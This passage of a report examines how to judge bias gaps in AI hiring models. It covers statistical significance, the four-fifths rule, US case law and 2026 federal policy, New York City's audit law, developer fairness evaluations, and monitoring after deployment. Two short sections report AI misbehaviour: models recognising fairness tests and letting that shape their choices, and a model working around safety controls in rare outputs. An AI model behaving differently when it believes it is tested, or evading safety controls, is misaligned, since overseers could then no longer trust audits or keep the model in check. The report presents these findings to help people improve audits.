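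The second rule comes from two Supreme Court decisions of 1977. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of a Texas county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand juries over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was roughly 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked that in such large samples, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Courts here use "standard deviation" for what earlier sections call the standard error, so the number of standard deviations is z.

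*Hazelwood School District v. United States* applied the same arithmetic to hiring. Of the 405 teachers the district hired in two years, 15 were Black. If the hiring area excluded the city of St. Louis, 5.7% of its qualified teachers were Black and the expected number of Black hires was 23, so the actual number was less than two standard deviations below it. If the area included the city, the share was 15.4% and the expected number was 62, which put the actual number more than six standard deviations below it. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which comparison was right. Counterfactual pairs avoid that dispute because both groups have the same qualifications by design.

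The table applies both rules to two pairs of selection rates.

| Applicants per group | z for 50% and 45% (impact ratio 0.90) | z for 10% and 7% (impact ratio 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 71 | 76 |

The two pairs have almost the same z-score in each row, but at every sample size the first satisfies the four-fifths rule and the second breaks it. With 100 applicants per group, the rates in the second pair differ by three people, which chance could easily produce. From about 800 applicants per group, the rates within each pair differ by more than two standard deviations, and that number grows as the sample does.

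The 14-model hiring audit by Gao and colleagues shows the same conflict. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names is nearly 14 standard deviations from zero if the pairs are independent, but its impact ratio is 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, with an impact ratio of 0.79, is the only gap in the audit that fails both tests. Bommasani and colleagues also counted only gaps that failed both tests, and looked at each position separately because the Guidelines assess adverse impact job by job.

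### Must a plaintiff show that the gap matters?

Under the Guidelines, a difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The Guidelines don't define practical significance, and courts disagree about whether a plaintiff has to prove it.

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers and others challenged a drug test that used hair samples. Over eight years, about 1.3% of the tests of Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with 0.3% for white ones. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the trial court thought it was too small to matter. The impact ratio based on pass rates is 0.99, even though Black officers and cadets failed about four times as often as white ones.

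The federal appeals court for the First Circuit reversed, holding that the plaintiffs did not have to show practical significance. It found no such requirement in Title VII and considered the concept too vague for judges to apply consistently. It also thought other parts of the law would keep trivial cases out. An employer can still defend a practice that serves its business, and showing that a small difference is statistically significant usually takes a large sample, which plaintiffs often don't have.

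That last reason doesn't apply to language models. A plaintiff with access to the model can generate a million answers, so the significance test no longer filters out trivial gaps. A court that followed *Jones* would have to filter them out at later stages of the case, or use a standard error that accounts for repeated names and résumés.

The Second Circuit took the opposite approach in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), which concerned an exam for promotion to police sergeant. The exam was passed by 50 of 64 Black candidates (78%) and 455 of 508 white candidates (90%). The impact ratio was 0.87 and the difference was 2.68 standard deviations. The court still found the difference in pass rates too small, partly because it would have lost statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed. With 52 passes, the difference falls to 1.98 standard deviations, just under two.

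The two-candidate test doesn't measure practical significance well either, because it mostly detects small samples. Suppose a model selects 50.5% of one group and 50.0% of the other, with a million independent answers for each. About 3,600 decisions would have to change before the gap stopped being statistically significant, so the result is robust by this test even though the impact ratio is 0.99.

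*Apsley v. Boeing* (2012) is closer to the problem of very large audits. Older workers claimed discrimination after Boeing sold its plants in Kansas and Oklahoma and the buyer rehired most of the workforce. The Tenth Circuit accepted that the disparity was statistically significant but not that it was large enough to show a policy of discrimination. The court did not say how large a disparity would be enough, and this is the vagueness that concerned the First Circuit.

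### Unequal results and unequal treatment

The four-fifths rule belongs to the law of disparate impact, which covers neutral practices with unequal results. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. The Justice Department sets out the procedure in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

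1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Disparate treatment means making a decision about someone because of their group. An audit that changes only the names measures something closer to this, since no neutral requirement separates the two applicants. Title VII protects "any individual" and sets no minimum effect. An employer that rejects one woman because she is a woman has broken the law, even if it hires many other women.

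Not every nonzero gap in an audit is illegal. Disparate treatment normally requires intent, and it is not obvious that anyone intends a language model's response to a name. An employer that learns about the gap and keeps using the model is in a weaker position. But under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, knowing that a policy will harm a group is not the same as adopting it for that reason. How courts will apply these ideas to a purchased model is unsettled.

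The size of a gap also matters when a plaintiff uses statistics to prove intent. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted statistics as proof of a pattern of intentional discrimination, but it considered the statistics alongside individuals' accounts of how the company had treated them. A two-point gap in an audit is much weaker support for such a claim than the near-total exclusion of a group.

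Discrimination law applies whichever group is disadvantaged. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard to prove disparate treatment, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the same reasoning covers disparate impact. The audited models released since 2024 mostly favour Black applicants and women, so white applicants and men could bring claims based on the same kind of evidence.

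Correcting a gap can also create legal risk. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. Adding points to one group's scores to raise an impact ratio would be open to the same objection. Hiding the names from the model is much easier to defend, because it treats every applicant alike.

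### How far audit evidence reaches a real employer

A court has to decide what happened to real applicants, which an audit with invented applicants doesn't directly show. The employer may use another version of the model or a longer prompt, and either can change the gap. A recruiter may also overrule the model. An audit of the same model under other conditions is a reason to investigate the employer's system, but it doesn't measure that system's gap.

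Even an audit of the exact system gives little evidence about any one person. Suppose the system selects 52% of applicants with one set of names and 50% with the other, and whenever the name changes the decision, the applicant is rejected under the second set. Of 10,000 applicants with the second set of names, the system rejects 5,000, and 200 of those would have been selected under the other names. A rejected applicant who knew only the audit result could show a 4% chance that the name made the difference. Rerunning that person's own application under other names would be far better evidence, provided the employer had kept the application, the prompt and the model version.

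An audit that changes only the names on applications can miss a disparity that violates the four-fifths rule. Suppose a model ignores names but rejects everyone with a break in their employment history and selects half of the rest. If 20% of one group and 40% of the other have such a break, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The impact ratio is 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8, yet changing the names would reveal no gap. Only data on real applicants, or on realistic ones who differ as the real groups do, can reveal this kind of disparity.

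### New York City requires a calculation but sets no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The city's rules require these figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and every combination of the two. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

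The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool, and the rules don't require a significance test or confidence interval. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. With seven racial or ethnic categories and two sexes, a summary may compare 14 groups, some of them small, so random error alone can push the lowest ratio well below 0.8.

The median can also make a scoring tool look fairer than it is in use. If one group's scores are a tenth of a standard deviation lower and the groups are equally large, the published ratio will be about 0.92. But if an employer takes only the top 1%, the ratio would be about 0.76, as the previous section's calculation shows.

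Auditors normally use historical data from real applicants, which can reveal effects of neutral practices that a test that only changes names would miss. If there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. The rules also allow an audit to combine data from several employers. In the study by Bommasani and colleagues, combining positions hid most of the adverse impact.

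### Federal policy since April 2025

Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in an opinion requested by the EEOC's chair, that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group, so an employer who fears liability for unequal results will be tempted to use quotas to balance its workforce. This resembles Meehl's argument that everything correlates with everything else, but the office uses it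 to conclude that courts should impose liability only when a disparity suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The opinion makes the rest of the case harder for plaintiffs, though it doesn't replace 80% with another number. It treats aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures as "presumptively job-related", so only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost.

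These requirements would be a serious obstacle to a claim against a game-based test like the one pymetrics used, but less of an obstacle to a claim based on names. A controlled audit is good evidence of causation, a name has no plausible connection to job performance, and removing it before the model reads the résumé is easy. Linking the audit to the employer's own decisions would still be harder.

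The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders object that it relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They argue that the majority in that case had already reconciled disparate impact with disparate treatment, and that decades of Supreme Court decisions have applied both without finding a constitutional conflict.

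Several agencies have their own copy of the Guidelines or refer to them in their rules, so the Guidelines are disappearing in stages:

- The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal government, removed its references to them through an interim rule. OPM still requires federal hiring procedures to be related to the job. The change took effect on July 31, 2026, and the law firm NT Lakis expects it to have limited practical effect on private employers.
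- The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) repealed the copy that applied to federal contractors, with effect from October 26, 2026. The rule states that it doesn't affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.
- The EEOC plans to withdraw the interpretive parts of its own copy. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda, as summarised by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

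On that schedule, the EEOC's copy is still in force in December 2026. Another law firm, Seyfarth, advises that existing requirements apply until the commission acts. Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the best-known federal source of the four-fifths rule, but Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability would remain. Applicants could still sue, and courts could consider selection ratios and standard deviations.

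### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* could show how courts will treat automated screening. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that companies using its software had passed him over for more than 100 positions because of his race, age and disability. Other plaintiffs later joined him. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the judge has allowed the plaintiffs to treat Workday as an employer under federal law, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. Employers who use the software can also be liable.

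In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers, according to Gao and colleagues. The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminated. The age claims rest on a separate statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded disparate impact under that statute from its opinion. The plaintiffs have also brought claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which a change in federal policy doesn't affect.

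### State and European rules

Some states have extended their own discrimination laws to automated hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, whether or not they intended it. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including how recent and thorough the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. A well-documented audit could therefore help a California employer's case, but it could hurt the case if it found a gap and the employer did not act on it.

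The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. In limited circumstances, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose. The article sets no maximum gap or minimum impact ratio, so a provider has to justify its own threshold.

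The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties on recruitment systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so providers should check the current text of the Act for the date.

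## How should a deployer decide which disparities matter?

A deployer is an organisation that uses a model, such as an employer that screens applications with one. The law leaves most deployers to choose how large a gap they will accept. They should choose before they see the audit results, but people disagree about what to base the limit on.

### Three views of a small gap

On the strictest view, any effect of a name on a decision is a defect, however small. A name has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, and an applicant who loses an interview because of it loses just as much whether the average gap is 10 points or 0.1. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives a related reason for chatbots to ignore what a name suggests about its owner: a name is an unreliable guide to gender or race.

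No model can meet this standard exactly, because a name almost always shifts the probabilities a little. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) makes a similar point about political balance. If two answers had to contain words like "although" in exactly the same position, models would rarely pass, even when their answers were balanced. Some users may also like the effect of a name, as when ChatGPT more often gives a story a female protagonist for users with female-sounding names. Name effects have no such justification in hiring, so the strict view is still persuasive wherever an employer can easily hide names.

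Others would act only on gaps above a margin based on harm, because effort is limited. An employer that treats every statistically significant gap as urgent could spend months on a gap of 0.1 points while a 10-point gap in another job goes unaddressed. The weakness of this view is that the deployer sets the margin but rejected applicants bear the loss. A margin that ignores the number of people affected can also hide a large total harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) acknowledges that individual users are unlikely to notice the differences it reports, but that even rare patterns could be harmful in aggregate.

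A third approach is to compare the model with the process it replaces. If an employer rejects a model because of a small gap, human recruiters will screen the applicants instead, and in field experiments recruiters favoured white names by 1.6 to 3.2 points. But the employer could also use the same model with the names hidden. If the recruiters strongly favoured white names and the model slightly favours Black ones, switching to the model makes the gap smaller but puts applicants with white names at a disadvantage instead.

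Each of these views is most useful for a different decision. The strict view supports removing a needless influence when that is easy to do. The harm-based margin helps an employer decide which problems to fix first, and the comparison with recruiters helps it decide whether to use the model at all.

### An invented case with 500,000 applicants

In a hypothetical case, an employer plans to let a model decide which applicants get a phone interview. The employer expects 500,000 applications a year from each of two groups, A and B. Its audit uses a million queries, 100 names per group and 2,500 résumés. The model advances group B 0.7 percentage points less often than group A, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.1.

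Suppose the employer finds this same gap in two kinds of hiring. The model advances 56% of group A for warehouse jobs and 2% for a graduate scheme.

The employer should begin by writing down what the model decides and who is harmed by its mistakes. If the model wrongly advances someone, the employer wastes half an hour on the phone. If it wrongly rejects someone, the applicant loses a chance of a job and will probably never learn why. Wrongful rejections affect the employer so little that it may not notice them unless it looks.

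Next, the employer should set the smallest effect of interest from the consequences. For the total harm, a rough break-even point is:

smallest gap worth fixing = cost of the fix / (applicants affected × harm per lost interview)

Suppose hiding the names would cost $100,000, including a new audit. One interview in ten leads to a job, and the employer puts the harm of losing a job at $1,000, so each lost interview counts as $100. The break-even gap is 100,000 / (500,000 × 100) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The $1,000 is a value judgement, and using $10,000 instead would lower the break-even gap to 0.02 points, so the employer should publish its figure for others to dispute.

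A small employer could use this formula to excuse large disparities. With only 5,000 applicants from group B, the break-even gap is 20 points. The employer therefore also needs a limit on how far a name can reduce each person's chances. A minimum impact ratio of 0.95 would allow a gap of 2.8 points for the warehouse jobs but only 0.1 points for the graduate scheme.

### Comparing the gap with the limits

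The table compares the gap with both limits, using an interval that allows for repeated names and résumés.

| | Warehouse jobs | Graduate scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Group A advanced | 56.0% | 2.0% |
| Group B advanced | 55.3% | 1.3% |
| Impact ratio (95% interval) | 0.99 (0.98 to 0.99) | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.85) |
| Group B applicants advanced | 276,500 | 6,500 |
| Number at group A's rate | 280,000 | 10,000 |
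| Shortfall (95% interval) | 3,500 (1,500 to 5,500) | 3,500 (1,500 to 5,500) |
| Total harm: gap below 0.2 points? | no | no |
| Individual chances: ratio above 0.95? | yes | no |

The shortfall is the same in both columns, but the graduate scheme takes away about a third of group B's interviews.

If the number of interviews is fixed, closing the gap would give group B only 1,750 more interviews, because group A's rate would fall as group B's rose. The shortfall is also a net figure. Suppose changing the name would change 5% of group B's warehouse decisions, or 25,000. A shortfall of 3,500 means that 14,250 people in group B would have gained an interview under the other names and 10,750 would have lost one.

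Repeating an identical warehouse request might change 4% of decisions, but those random changes favour neither group on average, so they don't explain the gap. The employer can check this by comparing two lists of names from the same group. If the results for those lists differ by only 0.1 points, a gap of 0.7 points between groups is unlikely to come from the choice of names. Martorell and colleagues used neutral countries for the same kind of check in their study of requests about power, and refusal rates for those countries differed by no more than 0.5 points.

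The employer also needs to measure the process that the model would replace. Suppose its recruiters review matched warehouse applications without knowing about the test, and their gap is 2.0 points against group B, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.5. The model's gap is 1.3 points smaller, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.3 to 2.9. The model is probably less biased than the recruiters, but the evidence is not conclusive. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the recruiters' gap, because they can't review a million applications.

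Finally, the employer should calculate the gap separately for each type of job. If the whole shortfall came from one of ten equally common types of warehouse job, the gap there would be seven points and the impact ratio about 0.88, which is below the employer's limit. If the audit's résumés were spread evenly across the ten types, the standard error for each would be about 0.5 points, so the employer would easily detect a gap of seven points but could miss a gap of one.

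### Choosing what to do

The table gives one reasonable rule for each result. It assumes that the employer has also checked each kind of job separately.

| Where the interval for the gap lies | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below both limits | deploy and monitor |
| Above the limit for total harm only | fix the gap, and deploy in the meantime only if the existing process is no better |
| Above the limit for individual chances | don't let the model reject anyone until a fix works |
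| Across either limit | collect more evidence, and apply any cheap fix now |

For the warehouse jobs, the employer should hide the names before deploying the model. It could defend deploying first if the fix took months, but hiding names is much quicker. For the graduate scheme, it should not let the model reject anyone until a new audit shows that the fix works. It could still use the model for a restricted task, such as extracting dates and qualifications from résumés, if it also checked the model for bias on that task.

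An employer that needs more evidence should add names and résumés before it adds queries. If the gap exceeds the limit on differences in individual applicants' chances and the employer has no affordable fix, it should not deploy the model for that decision. If recruiters show a larger gap than the model, that would be a reason to change their process as well.

Each fix needs an audit designed to test it. Once the employer hides names, applications that differ only by name become identical, so the original audit will show almost no gap whatever problems remain. The employer has to vary other clues, such as pronouns and club memberships, and compare selection rates among real applicants.

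Some fixes overcorrect, as the instruction to favour women did in the Bocconi study. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the slightly higher ratings for women and minorities in the audit by Tambe and colleagues may also be an overcorrection by developers trying to remove bias, with undesirable effects of its own. The new audit should therefore test for gaps in both directions and check that the model still recognises qualified applicants.

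### How developers judge their own results

OpenAI and Anthropic publish bias scores for their models but don't say what score would block a release. They mostly compare a model with its predecessors and describe small differences qualitatively.

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name. They took 1.1 million real requests in English and generated new answers under names from different groups. They then had GPT-4o judge whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. They did not tell it which answer had gone to which user.

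Chance can produce a pair of responses that looks like a stereotype. In one request for project ideas, the model took the abbreviation ECE to mean either education or engineering. If it chooses each meaning half the time for everyone, a woman will get education and a man engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another 25%. The team therefore subtracted the rate of reverse pairs from the rate of stereotypical pairs, which gives zero in this example. For GPT-4o-mini, reverse pairs were about a tenth as common as stereotypical ones across tasks, so chance explained little of what the study found.

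In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The team wanted to reduce these rates further but did not say what rate would be low enough. OpenAI says the method will inform decisions about deployment. Its summary reports harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of all cases and in less than 1% of the cases where the name changed the answer, two rates that are easy to confuse.

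The low rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender, but at only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. A low rate for Hispanic and white names is therefore much less reassuring.

The study also found statistically significant differences that users may not notice. Across 100,000 requests, GPT-4o judged the answer to the woman to be the simpler one in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half. The difference remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. However, GPT-4o's ratings of simplicity correlated with people's at only 0.48, and Eloundou and colleagues say that users might not notice even a 53% to 47% split.

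Anthropic takes a similar approach to political even-handedness. It tests a model on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. The two requests in a pair are for help with opposite sides of an issue, and another model judges whether the answers are equally helpful. Two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored between 94% and 97%, and Anthropic called the differences among these four very small. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

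If each score were a share of 1,350 independent pairs, the difference between 94% and 97% would have a z of 3.8. The true figure is probably lower because each topic supplied nine pairs. Treating the four models as similar is sensible in any case, because changing the grader could shift a score by about three points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of the pairs they both graded. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

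Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also rely on comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It also gives results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which asks, for example, whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old was forgetful. A bias score of zero means the model's errors don't lean towards or away from stereotypes. When the text didn't contain the answer, Mythos 5.1 had a bias score of 0.03%, which Anthropic describes as "effectively zero".

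When the text did contain the answer, the bias score was −0.91%. The model was slightly more likely to say that the answer couldn't be determined when the right answer confirmed a stereotype. It also got about 10% of these questions wrong, which could easily matter more to a user than the slight bias in its errors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Such comparisons show whether a developer is making progress, but a model can improve and still be unsuitable for a particular job. An employer screening applicants also cannot rely on a developer's chat results. Eloundou and colleagues studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot, and note that OpenAI's policies prohibit some high-stakes automated decisions about other people.

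### Rare in use, but still many cases

A developer can also report how often a problem occurs in real use. This prevalence is usually much lower than the failure rate in a test, because tests concentrate on difficult requests:

prevalence = Σ (share of requests of each kind × failure rate for that kind)

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures bias both on a test and in real use. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The models showed moderate bias on the charged versions and little on the neutral ones. OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT answers in the same way and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed any sign of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people send politically slanted requests.

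Suppose 0.1% of requests are charged, 5% of the answers to those requests are biased, and no other answers are. The prevalence of biased answers is then 0.005%, but each charged request has a 5% chance of getting one. A company that builds a political discussion service should plan for the 5%, because a much larger share of its users' requests will be charged.

A low prevalence can still mean many cases. If a chatbot gives a billion answers, 0.01% of them is 100,000. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats in 2024, so a stereotype rate of 0.1% in those chats would affect about 150,000 of every billion chats. These counts don't show how much harm each answer does.

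Anything this rare is hard to measure. An auditor would have to check about 30,000 random answers and find no bias in any of them to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the prevalence is below 0.01%. The grader must also be extremely accurate, because wrongly flagging one unbiased answer in a thousand would give a measured prevalence of 0.1% when the true figure is zero. Requiring a score of zero would also be unrealistic, because on OpenAI's test even the reference answers written to illustrate objectivity don't score zero.

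Almost every job application has a name, but the gap in deployment also depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose the 0.7-point gap for the warehouse jobs comes entirely from borderline résumés, which make up 20% of the audit and have a gap of 3.5 points. If 40% of the real applicants are borderline, the overall gap will be 1.4 points, and the shortfall will be 7,000 people instead of 3,500.

Martorell and colleagues made part of this correction by weighting each model by its share of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. The bias they had found against American targets remained. The weights made the mix of models more realistic, but the requests still came from their own test.

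### Why a test may not match deployment

Technical details can change a measured bias even when the requests are the same. Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the user's name in two ways, through ChatGPT's memory feature and through a profile that users write about themselves. Stereotype rates were about twice as high with the memory feature. An employer should therefore audit its complete system, including the prompt and the software that prepares each application, instead of the model alone.

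A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the models described most of the obvious comparisons as fairness tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which did not specifically measure bias between groups. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A deployer can reduce the risk that a model will recognise its audit by using real documents and its normal request format.

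Real text also contains fewer signs of identity than test requests do. Hai and Li found that a simple classifier detected demographic information in a model's internal activity almost perfectly when every text mentioned a group, but much less well when most texts did not. The average gap between groups shrinks for the same reason. If only 15% of chats include a name, the average gap over all chats is 15% of the gap in chats with names, and an auditor needs about 44 times as many chats to detect it. Selecting only the chats with names avoids most of that increase.

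### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. A test of 3,000 requests, even realistic ones, would miss about three times in four a failure that occurs in 0.01% of outputs.

An employer can monitor the selection rates of its real applicants, but small gaps take time to detect. For the warehouse jobs, the employer needs about 79,000 applicants per group, or eight weeks of applications, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point gap. For the graduate scheme, it needs only about 5,200 per group, which takes four days. If the employer tests for a gap every week at the 5% level, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it needs a stricter threshold for weekly checks.

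A gap between real applicants may also reflect differences in their experience or qualifications. To isolate the effect of names, the employer can regularly rerun a sample of real applications under different names, if privacy law allows it. If changing the name flips 5% of decisions in a sample of 10,000 applications, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of names. An employer that already hides names should change the remaining clues to applicants' demographic group instead.

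The employer should repeat the full audit whenever the model, the prompt or the type of job changes. It should also decide before release who has the authority to suspend the model and how large a gap would require them to do so.
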